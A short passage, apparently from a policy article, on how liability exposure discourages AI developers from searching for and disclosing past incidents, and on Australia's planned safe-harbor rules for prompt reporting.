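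That review of past incidents also raises a liability problem. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went looking, and what a developer finds and discloses can later be used in a lawsuit. A developer that never searched its records would have less to disclose, which gives developers a reason not to search. Australia's planned rules are expected to weaken that incentive by giving companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly. The protection would have to exclude companies that keep poor records or don't search them, because otherwise developers could still limit their liability by not looking for incidents.
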